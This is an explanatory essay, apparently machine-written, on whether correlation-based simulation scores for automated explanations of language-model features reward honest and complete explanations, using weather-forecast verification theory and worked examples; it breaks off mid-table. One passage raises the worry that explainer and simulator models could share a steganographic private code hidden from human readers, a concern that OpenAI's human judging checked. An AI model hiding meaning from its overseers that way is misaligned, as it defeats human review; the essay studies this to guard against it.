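# Whether correlation-based simulation scores reward honest and complete feature explanations

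## How simulation scoring grades an explanation of a feature

Simulation scoring is an automatic way to grade a short written explanation of one component inside a language model. A second language model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the component will respond to each word of a text. The grade is the correlation between those predictions and the component's real responses. OpenAI published the method in May 2023, and interpretability researchers still use it in 2026. Some of them take a high grade as a sign that the explanation is accurate. For this reason, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) restricts one of its comparisons mostly to high-scoring neurons. An accurate explanation should claim no more than the evidence supports and cover every input that activates the component, even weakly, but a correlation may or may not reflect these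 two qualities.

### Features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes many internal numbers for each token. A feature is any one of these numbers, and its activation is its value on a given token. The most obvious features are the network's neurons, but they are hard to explain because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) discusses a suspected cause called superposition, in which a network may represent more features than it has neurons, so that each neuron carries parts of several features.

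A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that tries to pull the mixture apart. It rewrites the model's internal state at some layer, a list of numbers x, as another list c that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds x from c. In Cunningham and colleagues' version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

M is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses weights to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term measures the error in reconstructing x as x̂. The second sums the absolute values of the entries of c, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry of c is a feature, and the whole set is the SAE's dictionary.

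SAE dictionaries usually have more features than people can grade. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features. Bricken and colleagues (2023), writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, studied a dictionary of 4,096 features and had one annotator grade 162 features and neurons blind.

### From top excerpts to a correlation

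OpenAI had faced the same problem of scale with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set out to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In their procedure, an explainer writes an explanation and a simulator tests it. They used GPT-4 for both.

The researchers run a large body of text through GPT-2 XL, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the 64-token excerpts on which it activates most. Zhang and Wang say the explainer, GPT-4, sees five of these excerpts, while Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that it sees the top 20 out of 50,000. Before showing the activations to GPT-4, the researchers set negative values to zero and convert the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If the neuron is active on fewer than a fifth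 of the tokens, the prompt lists only the tokens with a value above zero, so that GPT-4 does not have to find the pattern among long runs of zeros. GPT-4 then writes a short phrase, such as "legal terms and court case references".

Bills and colleagues used the score to guide their choice of top excerpts. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, reports that they got the best scores with the top five activations, that more examples hardly helped, and that examples with weaker activations lowered the scores. This choice affects completeness because an explainer that sees only the strongest activations has little basis for describing the weak ones.

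The simulator then receives the explanation and a text, but no activations. For each token, it assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator puts 10% on 0, 70% on 1 and 20% on 2, the predicted activation is 1.1.

That leaves two series of the same length, the real activations aₜ and the simulated ones sₜ, where t runs over the tokens. The score is their Pearson correlation:

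r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the means of the two series. The score lies between −1 and 1, and guessing gives a score near 0. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out the formula from OpenAI's released code, with sums over the tokens of all the excerpts pooled together. The score is therefore a single correlation rather than an average of one per excerpt, and correctly predicting which excerpts activate the feature at all counts towards it.

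Suppose a feature responds to the names of months, and more strongly to March than to April. The text is "Rain fell in March and April", and each word counts as one token.

| | Rain | fell | in | March | and | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulated from "names of months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated from "weather and the calendar" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

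The real activations have a mean of 2, so their deviations from it are −2, −2, −2, 6, −2 and 2. The predictions from "names of months" have a mean of 3 and deviations of −3, −3, −3, 6, −3 and 6. The products of each token's two deviations add up to 72. The squared deviations add up to 56 for the real activations and 108 for the predictions, so r = 72 / √(56 × 108), or about 0.93. The looser explanation makes the simulator also predict activation on "Rain", where the feature is inactive. The products then add up to 60 and the squared deviations to 56 and 102, which lowers the score to about 0.79.

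So a false alarm lowers the score. The prediction for April was more than twice the real activation, but the score stayed above 0.9. Dividing every prediction by three would not have changed the score, because the formula removes the mean and scale of each series. If the simulator predicts the same value everywhere, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined. Bricken and colleagues scored such cases as zero.

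### Which texts go into the score

The same explanation can score very differently on different texts, and Bills and colleagues reported two versions of the score. Random-only scoring uses five excerpts drawn uniformly at random. Top-and-random scoring uses five of the neuron's top-activating excerpts and five random ones.

Random excerpts represent what the model reads better than top excerpts do, but many features are almost never active on them. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, so if the mentions occur independently, there is about a 3% chance that the sample includes one. Otherwise, the real activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. Adding top excerpts guarantees that the sample includes nonzero activations to predict.

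Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for top-and-random scoring. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, there may be no short explanation of it, so even a good explainer could get a low random-only score. Top-and-random scores let Bills and colleagues test the method as if polysemanticity were already solved.

Both reasons are fair, but the mixed sample changes what the score measures. Bricken and colleagues note in a footnote that a sparse feature is inactive on most random samples, so top-and-random scoring in effect tests whether the simulator can distinguish the feature's large activations from zero. Intermediate activations enter the sample mostly by chance, for instance when they occur near a peak, so an explanation could omit or misdescribe them and lose little of its score.

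Most of the scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that the average was about 0.15 and fell in the later layers. A little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. In its summary, OpenAI writes that, according to GPT-4, these explanations account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than that they account for the neuron's behavior as a whole.

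### Two checks on the correlation

Bills and colleagues did not take it for granted that a correlation was the right thing to compute. Their gold standard was ablation scoring, which asks whether the simulated activations could stand in for the real ones inside the model. They run GPT-2 XL on a text, overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulated values, and measure how far the model's predictions of the next token move. The score is

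1 − Eₓ[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / Eₓ[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

In this formula, m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, a probability for every possible next token at each position. m(x, n = s(x)) is the output when simulated values replace the activations of neuron n, and m(x, n = μ) is the output when the neuron's mean activation μ replaces them everywhere. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, averaged over token positions, and Eₓ is the average over texts. The score is 1 if the simulated values leave the output unchanged and 0 if they preserve it no better than the constant μ does.

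Ablation scoring is stricter than correlation about scale. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which uses both scores on vision models, notes that simulated activations must have the right scale before they are put into the network. A prediction three times too large will move the network's output away from its original value. OpenAI's pipeline therefore has a calibration step that converts the 0-to-10 predictions into the neuron's own units. Chen shows that this step does not change the correlation, provided that the fitted slope is positive.

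It also takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well. This agreement supports the choice of formula, but it is weaker evidence about the explanations because both scores start from the same simulated activations. If GPT-4 interprets a vague phrase generously when it simulates, that interpretation affects both scores.

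The other check used human judges. GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated activations from them, so the two copies could in principle have settled on a private code of phrases that predicted activations well but told a human reader nothing. Atkinson and Feucht call this the worry about steganography. Bills and colleagues had contractors judge explanations, and the contractors tended to prefer those that scored higher. This is decent evidence against a private code but weaker evidence of accuracy, because a preference only ranks one explanation against another. The better explanation may still overstate what the neuron does or leave out half of it.

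### The score moves to sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers began using the score within months. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and wanted to show that the resulting features were easier to understand than the alternatives. They compared average top-and-random scores for SAE features, neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions (principal and independent component analysis), using 150 features for each method. The SAE features scored much higher than the others in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer the gain was minimal.

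Their paper prints the first five features of one dictionary, in the dictionary's arbitrary order, which makes a fairer sample than the usual showcase:

| Explanation by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w' | 0.55 |
| the number '5', with moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
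| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

Bricken and colleagues followed the same outline, with Anthropic's model Claude as explainer and simulator, but changed the parts that matter most for weak activations. They thought their own earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples, because many neurons seem to respond to one thing until one checks the lower activations. So they divided each feature's activation range into evenly spaced intervals and sampled from all of them. They used 60 examples of nine tokens per feature, or 540 predictions, with half the examples drawn from across the intervals. They also used Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the two series rather than their values. The "autointerpretability scores" quoted from the two papers therefore measure somewhat different things.

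The original form of simulation scoring is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining polysemantic neurons, defines its score as the Pearson correlation between simulated and true activations on held-out text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests the reliability of four scores, including simulation. Two of the others, detection and fuzzing, come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by the research group EleutherAI. In detection, a model reads the explanation and judges whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked tokens in the text activate the feature.

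### What honest and complete mean

Yes-or-no scores like these involve precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs matching an explanation that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that also match the explanation. EleutherAI's blog gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because it matches every use of "stop". The explanation "stop after don't" has high precision but misses "won't stop", so its recall is low. EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased toward recall, so a broad explanation can score well even though it matches inputs that don't activate the feature.

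In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues read an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to some concept. An explanation therefore needs both high precision, to satisfy "only", and high recall, to satisfy "all".

A yes-or-no reading, however, ignores how strongly the feature activates. An explanation is honest if its claims match the evidence in both content and strength, and complete if it covers everything that activates the feature, weakly or strongly. "Names of months" has perfect precision for the invented feature above, and perfect recall on that one sentence, but it implies that March and April activate the feature equally, when the actual activations were 8 and 4. "Names of months, March about twice as strongly as April" would be more honest. Of the five printed explanations, the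 one for the number '5' comes closest to this standard in form, because it describes a secondary response as moderate to low. Its score of 0.57 does not establish whether that description is correct.

A simulation score alone cannot show whether an explanation is good, because it depends on both the explanation and the simulator. A precise explanation scores poorly if the simulator cannot apply it. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators improved with model size in the OpenAI experiments but had not reached human quality, and Cunningham and colleagues add that the language models of 2023 struggled with patterns that depend on the previous or the next token. The score also depends on the feature. Bills and colleagues held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the feature to match them, repeating the process with a new explanation each round. The average top-and-random score in layer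 10 was 0.147 for ordinary neurons and 0.718 for the directions found this way. For "actions performed by a subject or object", the score of −0.11 could mean that GPT-4 described the feature badly, that it misapplied a fair description, or that the feature has no short description.

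## What weather forecasters learned about correlation as a score

The simulator in simulation scoring does a job much like a weather forecaster's. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had already been arguing about how to grade forecasts for over half a century. The resulting theory identifies the scores under which an honest forecast is the best one, and it shows what a correlation leaves out.

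### Hedging and proper scores

A forecaster hedges by reporting something other than what they believe to get a better score. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Honestly reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% gives an expected penalty of 0.30, so the forecaster scores better by overstating their confidence.

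The Brier score removes this temptation by squaring the difference. If the forecaster states a probability p, the expected penalty is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its expected value here is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which is highest at 0.7 as well. It is harsher about false certainty, because a forecaster who gave an event no chance at all gets a score of minus infinity if the event happens.

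Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports the probabilities P when the outcomes follow the probabilities Q, with higher scores being better. The score is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. A score can look sensible and still fail this test. One of Gneiting and Raftery's examples is the linear score, which works like the logarithmic score without the logarithm. It encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the outcomes they already consider most likely.

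*Proper* describes the incentive a score creates, so it matters most when someone acts on the score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) describes scores as reward systems for human experts and argues that an expert's stated probability should not depend on which reward system is used. The same problem can arise with an explainer model that has no intention to hedge. If researchers write ten explanations and keep the highest-scoring one, an improper score can lead them to keep one that overstates or understates the evidence.

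### Scores for a single predicted number

The simulator predicts a single number for each token, which statisticians call a point forecast. It is less obvious what makes a point forecast honest, because the forecaster thinks many values are possible but has to report one.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much can go wrong when nobody specifies which number forecasters should report. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scored three forecasters, with lower scores being better. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true expected value each day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

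| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error and the optimist wins on relative error, although neither of them knows anything about the day ahead. The reason is that each score has its own best answer. Absolute error is lowest, on average, for the median of the forecaster's beliefs, while squared error is lowest for the mean. Gneiting calls a score consistent for the mean if reporting the mean always gives the best expected score. Squared error is consistent in this sense, and so, under mild conditions, are exactly the scores of the form

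S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is a convex function. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) still uses this characterization.

The choice between mean and median matters a lot for sparse features. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on three out of ten uses of a word and at 0 on the rest, and the explanation doesn't distinguish these uses. Predicting the median, 0, minimizes absolute error, so an explanation that left the word out would beat one that mentioned it. Predicting the mean, 3, minimizes squared error. The simulator's weighted average is a mean, so squared error is a natural way to score it.

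This theory doesn't cover correlation. Gneiting's scores average penalties calculated separately for each case, whereas each case's contribution to a correlation depends on the means and standard deviations of the whole sample.

### What a high correlation leaves out

Weather services often compare a forecast with a trivial alternative. For predictions f and outcomes y, the mean-square-error skill score is

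SS = 1 − MSE / s_y²

where MSE is the average squared difference between f and y, and s_y is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The denominator is the error of someone who predicts the average outcome every time. A perfect forecast therefore has an SS of 1, a forecast no better than that constant has an SS of 0, and a worse one has a negative SS.

The mean squared error depends on the spread of the two series, their correlation and the gap between their means:

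MSE = s_f² + s_y² − 2r·s_f·s_y + (f̄ − ȳ)²

Dividing by s_y² and rearranging gives

SS = r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − ((f̄ − ȳ)/s_y)²

The first term is the squared correlation. The second, which meteorologists call conditional bias, penalizes predictions that vary too much or too little, given how well they track the outcomes. The last penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sets common standards for national weather services. Its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* makes all three terms mandatory for forecasts of a single value and credits the decomposition to a 1988 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, derived a version that measures skill against the historical climate average, which adds a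 fourth term for the gap between that average and the sample average. They concluded that the squared correlation measures a forecast's potential skill, which is the skill it would have if both kinds of bias were removed, rather than its actual skill.

The difference can be large. Suppose a feature's real activations on four tokens are (0, 0, 0, 10), with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.33.

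| Forecast | r | Penalty for wrong spread | Penalty for wrong average | SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 10) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| (5, 5, 5, 6) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.21 |

All three forecasts have a perfect correlation, but two of them are worse than predicting 2.5 every time.

This is why OpenAI's linear calibration step does not affect the simulation score. The step could turn (0, 0, 0, 1) into a perfect forecast, but the score would be 1 both before and after. The rank correlation that Bricken and colleagues used discards even more information. If every prediction were squared, a word predicted to activate the feature twice as strongly as another would now be predicted to activate it four times as strongly, and the rank correlation would stay the same.

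The earlier example about the names of months is a milder case. The simulator predicted 9 for both March and April, where the real activations were 8 and 4. The correlation was 0.93, which gives a potential skill of 0.86, but the actual skill was only 0.54 because the predictions were too high. The best linear calibration multiplies them by two thirds, which gives 6 for each month and raises the actual skill to 0.86. The remaining error comes from the explanation's failure to distinguish March from April, which stretching or shifting the predictions cannot fix. That failure lowers the correlation score by only 0.07.

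A forecast verification guide from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) uses ten days of real temperature forecasts as an example. The forecasts have a correlation of 0.914, an average error of 0.8 °C, and a skill score (SS) of about 0.80. Adding 20 °C to every forecast would leave the correlation at 0.914 but lower the SS to about −7.7.

Taylor (2000), in *Summarizing Multiple Aspects of Model Performance in a Single Diagram*, compared the yearly cycle of rainfall over India in 28 climate models with observations. Three models had similarly high correlations because they put the monsoon at the right time of year, but the difference between the wet and dry seasons was far too small in one of them and far too large in another. Taylor also compared an old and a revised version of one model. For air pressure at sea level, the revised version had a slightly smaller error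 because the size of its variations was more realistic, but its correlation was slightly lower, so choosing by correlation would have favored the old version.

WMO's manual points out that a forecast needs a correlation above about 0.5 to be useful in its raw form. If the predictions have the right average and vary as much as the outcomes do, the decomposition reduces to

SS = r² − (r − 1)² = 2r − 1

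which is positive only when r is above 0.5. A forecaster with a lower correlation should make more cautious predictions. The penalty for wrong spread disappears when s_f = r·s_y, so a forecast with a correlation of 0.3 should vary only 30% as much as the outcomes.

OpenAI's neuron explanations had an average score of 0.15. At that score, predictions with the right average and the full spread would have an SS of −0.70. Shrinking them to 15% of the spread, the best calibration possible, would raise the SS to 0.02, barely better than predicting a constant. At a score of 0.8, which very few neurons reached, the best calibration would raise the SS only from 0.60 to 0.64. Calibration therefore matters most for low-scoring explanations, which are the large majority.

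Murphy and Epstein found this kind of overconfidence in a small sample of forecasts from a medium-range weather model. The model predicted the heights at which air pressure reaches given values, from one to ten days ahead. In forecasts more than about four days ahead, the actual skill was considerably lower than the potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. Those forecasts still contained detailed weather patterns that were no longer predictable. An explanation can have a similar fault if it describes a word as always activating a feature when the word does so only some of the time. If it exaggerates the effect of every trigger by the same factor, the correlation does not change.

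Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, concluded that neither the correlation nor its square is enough on its own to draw firm conclusions about absolute or relative performance. The limitation for relative performance is the bigger problem for interpretability research, where people often use simulation scores to rank explanations or methods.

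### Honest relative predictions win over a whole population

Correlation still gives some incentive to be honest. Over a whole population of tokens, predictions get the highest possible correlation when they match the true average activations, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant offset.

Let X be what the explanation allows the simulator to know about a token, such as that it is the name of a month, and let Y be the feature's real activation. The model computes Y exactly from the text, but a short explanation puts many tokens in the same group, so Y varies among tokens with the same X. The conditional mean μ(X) = E[Y | X] is the average activation within each group, and it is the honest prediction for someone who knows only X.

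Now take any prediction f(X) that is not constant. The difference between Y and μ(X) averages zero within every group, so it has no covariance with anything computed from X. Therefore

Cov(f, Y) = Cov(f, μ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large the covariance of two quantities can be:

Cov(f, μ) ≤ σ_f·σ_μ

The two sides are equal only if f = a + bμ for some positive b. Dividing by σ_f·σ_Y gives the limit on the correlation:

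ρ(f, Y) = Cov(f, μ) / (σ_f·σ_Y) ≤ σ_μ / σ_Y

So the best predictions are the conditional means or a positive linear rescaling of them. *REAL* (2026), a paper about training language models to grade answers, uses this argument to show that predictions with the lowest expected squared error also have the highest possible correlation. Statisticians call the limit σ_μ/σ_Y the correlation ratio, and *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) also interprets it as a maximum correlation.

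This result means that a correlation score can reward honesty about relative strength. For example, the explanation "names of months, March about twice as strongly as April" can score higher than "names of months" if the simulator uses the extra information.

Making an explanation more complete by adding a true detail about a weak trigger cannot lower the best correlation that a simulator could reach. The detail divides the tokens into finer groups, which can only increase σ_μ or leave it unchanged. The gain may be tiny, however, especially if a few very strong activations account for most of the variance.

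The proof also depends on which population the texts come from. The word in the earlier example activates a feature at 10 on three uses out of ten, for an average of 3. If half of the word's uses in a top-and-random sample come from the top excerpts, and all of those have an activation of 10, the sample average is 6.5. The best-scoring predictions will then exaggerate the word's effect compared with words whose averages the selection did not change. Squared error would favor the same exaggeration on this sample, so the problem is the choice of texts rather than correlation.

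### Small samples can reverse the ranking

The proof uses the means and standard deviations of a whole population, but a real score uses those of a sample, which vary with the outcomes in it. As a result, the honest ranking can score lower than another ranking.

Suppose item A always has an activation of 1. Item B has an activation of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 3. An honest forecaster predicts a higher value for B than for A. If the sample contains one of each, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, depending on whether the forecaster put the two items in the right order. B is higher than A only 30% of the time, so the expected correlation is

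0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A forecaster who ranks A above B gets +0.4. The correlation doesn't depend on the size of the difference, even though B is 9 above A when it is higher and only 1 below A when it is lower.

The problem shrinks as the sample grows. The next table gives the expected correlation for the honest ranking when the sample contains several independent copies of each item and the score pools all the copies.

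| Copies of each item | Expected r for the honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.19 |
| 3 | −0.05 |
| 4 | +0.05 |
| 10 | +0.25 |
| Whole population | +0.29 |

The reversed ranking has the same values with the opposite sign, so honest reporting starts to score higher at four copies of each item. This requires pooling the pairs into a single correlation. Averaging separate correlations for each pair would still give about −0.4, even with a million pairs. OpenAI's score is pooled in this way, which protects it from the worst of this problem.

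Squared error does not have this weakness because it adds up a separate penalty for each prediction. Even in a single pair, the honest predictions of 1 for A and 3 for B have an expected total squared error of 21, and swapping them raises it to 29.

The skill score SS, however, can fail in the same way as correlation because it divides by the sample variance. With one copy of each item, predicting 1 and 3 gives an expected SS of about −12, while predicting 1 and 0 gives about +0.26. When B turns out to be 0, the sample variance is very small, so even a moderate error produces a very large penalty. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this type are generally improper even when the score they are based on is proper. They also report that Murphy studied the problem in 1973 for the skill score based on the Brier score, and found that the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the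 number of independent forecasts grows, much as it does in the table above.

The 640 tokens in one of OpenAI's top-and-random samples may be too few for a reliable simulation score, because neighboring tokens are not independent and a sparse feature may be active on only a handful of them. CAWCR's guide similarly warns that the Brier skill score needs larger samples for rarer events. The two-item example proves that a reversal is possible, but its numbers are invented, so it can't be used to estimate how often reversals happen with real features.

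Small samples also make correlations imprecise, even when they give no incentive to hedge. *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill* (Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues, 2017) compared two sets of summer temperature forecasts for central Europe over 17 years. One set had a correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.82) and the other 0.80 (0.52 to 0.92). The interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.65, so the two sets may have been equally good. The paper recommended using about 40 years of past forecasts to detect such improvements reliably. Similarly, if one explanation scores 0.80 and another scores 0.56 on a few active tokens, the difference may not show that the first is better.

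### When the scale of the predictions matters

Defenders of simulation scoring can reply that the score should ignore scale. The 0-to-10 range is only OpenAI's convention, and nobody could tell from an explanation such as "names of months" whether the neuron's highest activation is 3 or 300. Penalizing the simulator for using the wrong units would therefore be a poor test of the explanation.

According to the WMO, most centers apply a simple correction to the mean and variance of their long-range forecasts before issuing them. Siegert and colleagues note that the squared correlation, or potential skill, equals the skill score of forecasts after the best linear correction. Potential skill is therefore a reasonable measure for someone who has past data and will make that correction anyway. The same reasoning supports scoring by correlation when researchers compare two explanations of the same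 feature on the same texts and care only about the pattern of activation.

Activation units may be arbitrary, but that is a weaker reason to ignore the offset than to ignore the scale, because zero usually means that the feature is inactive. The forecast (5, 5, 5, 6) implies that the feature is active on all four tokens, when it is active on only one. If we treat the forecast as four yes-or-no predictions, its precision is 25%, yet its correlation is still perfect.

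Scale matters when people compare features. Two explanations may both score 0.9 and lead the simulator to predict 9 for some token, even though one feature's real activation there is a hundred times the other's. The scores are also hard to compare across features. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's performance with how predictable the situations were. For correlation, the limit σ_μ/σ_Y differs between features, so a score of 0.6 may be close to the best a short explanation can achieve for one feature, while 0.8 may be well below the best for another.

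Predictions also need the right scale when they are compared with a threshold. Suppose someone uses them to flag tokens where a feature's activation is above 3. If the real activations are (0, 0, 0, 10), only the last token should be flagged. Predictions of (0, 0, 0, 1) produce no flags, and predictions of (5, 5, 5, 6) produce four.

The same goes for OpenAI's ablation test, which puts simulated activations into the network. Inserting (0, 0, 0, 1) would set the feature to a tenth of its real strength on the one token where it should be active. Inserting (5, 5, 5, 6) would activate it on three tokens where it should be off. A linear calibration would correct both forecasts completely, but fitting one requires a sample of the feature's real activations, which a person with only the written explanation doesn't have.

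## A feature with strong and weak triggers

Correlation ignores the overall scale of the predictions, but how much each token counts depends on its real activation relative to the others. Suppose a feature is active on 50 tokens of a 1,000-token text. Ten are French words with an activation of 10, and forty are Spanish words with an activation of 2. The other 950 tokens have an activation of 0.

The next table gives scores for five explanations of this feature, assuming the simulator takes each one literally. The simulator predicts 10 for every kind of token the explanation names, or a weaker strength if the explanation gives one, and 0 for everything else. Kind C is a group of 40 tokens on which the feature is inactive.

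| Explanation | Precision | Recall | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 0.93 |
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 0.74 |
| A, and B a fifth as strongly | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| B | 100% | 80% | 0.35 |
| A and C | 20% | 20% | 0.39 |

The explanation "A" misses 80% of the active tokens but scores 0.93, while very few of OpenAI's neuron explanations reached 0.8. "A and B" covers all of the active tokens and contains nothing false, but it scores much lower. A yes-or-no score on the same tokens would rank "A and B" above "A".

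### Why ten tokens outweigh forty

The mean activation is 0.18, so each A token is 9.82 above the mean, each B token is 1.82 above it, and each inactive token is 0.18 below it. The correlation formula multiplies these deviations by those of the predictions, so even when the predictions are perfect, each token contributes in proportion to its squared deviation. The ten A tokens contribute 85.5% of the total, the forty B tokens 11.8%, and the 950 inactive tokens 2.7%. One A token therefore counts as much as 29 B tokens. Statisticians use the term leverage for this kind of influence by a few points far from the mean.

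If a feature is sparse, its mean activation is close to zero. When a simulator gets some kinds of token exactly right and misses the rest, r² for such a feature is roughly the share of the summed squared activations that it got right. Here A contributes 10 × 10² = 1,000 and B contributes 40 × 2² = 160, so the explanation "A" scores about √(1,000/1,160), or 0.93. A trigger one-fifth as strong has to be 25 times as common to contribute the same amount.

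"A and B" loses points for a different reason. It treats all active tokens alike, so its score depends on how much their activations vary. If a share p of all tokens is active, and the activations on those tokens have mean m and standard deviation σ, then an explanation that identifies every active token but gives no strengths has

r² = 1 / (1 + σ² / ((1 − p)m²))

In the example, p is 0.05, m is 3.6 and σ is 3.2, which gives r = 0.74. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes judging explanations as yes-or-no classifiers, partly because a predictor could capture most of a sparse feature's variance by giving the mean nonzero activation wherever the feature should be active and zero elsewhere. By the formula, that holds only if σ is smaller than about m. In the example, such a predictor captures 55% of the variance, while marking only the A tokens captures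 86%.

Mentioning B can raise an explanation's score even if the explanation doesn't give exact strengths. With A fixed at 10, the score is 0.98 if the simulator predicts 1 for B and 0.99 if it predicts 3. Mentioning B scores worse than leaving it out only when the simulator predicts more than about 4.7 for B, over twice the true value. So "A, and weakly B" would probably score higher than "A", provided that the simulator acts on the word "weakly". The earlier proof that a true detail cannot lower the best possible correlation still holds, but only for a simulator that makes the best use of the detail. A simulator given "A and B" lacks the information that B is weak.

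B has no effect on the score if the sampled texts contain no B tokens. Suppose A and B tokens were both a hundred times rarer, and OpenAI's top-and-random sample contained five top excerpts with one A token each. If the other 635 tokens were typical of the text as a whole, there would be about a 78% chance that none of them was a B token. In that case, barring a stray mention of something else, "A", "A and B" and the explanation with strengths would all score 1. If the correlation were computed over all texts, B would affect the score, but still only slightly.

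*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) recommends scoring explanations of vision neurons by the correlation over all inputs. They object that most human studies show raters only the most activating images, which reveals nothing about weaker activations or about images that match the explanation but don't activate the neuron. Labeling every image would cost about $600 per explanation, so they sample images with a probability roughly proportional to the size of each image's term in the correlation. This needs about 30 times fewer labels than sampling at random. Applied to the explanation "A" above, the same rule would draw A tokens 97.6% of the time and B tokens 0.7% of the time. The estimate would still be accurate, because the B tokens barely affect the correlation, but raters would hardly ever see the B tokens that the explanation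 leaves out.

### Evidence that weak activations matter

How much this omission matters depends on what weak activations do in the network. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* tested this in 2024 on ResNet-50, an image classifier. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 validation images. For each neuron, they then ranked the images by how strongly they activated it and added up the sizes of the effects, starting with the strongest activation.

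| Most activating images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

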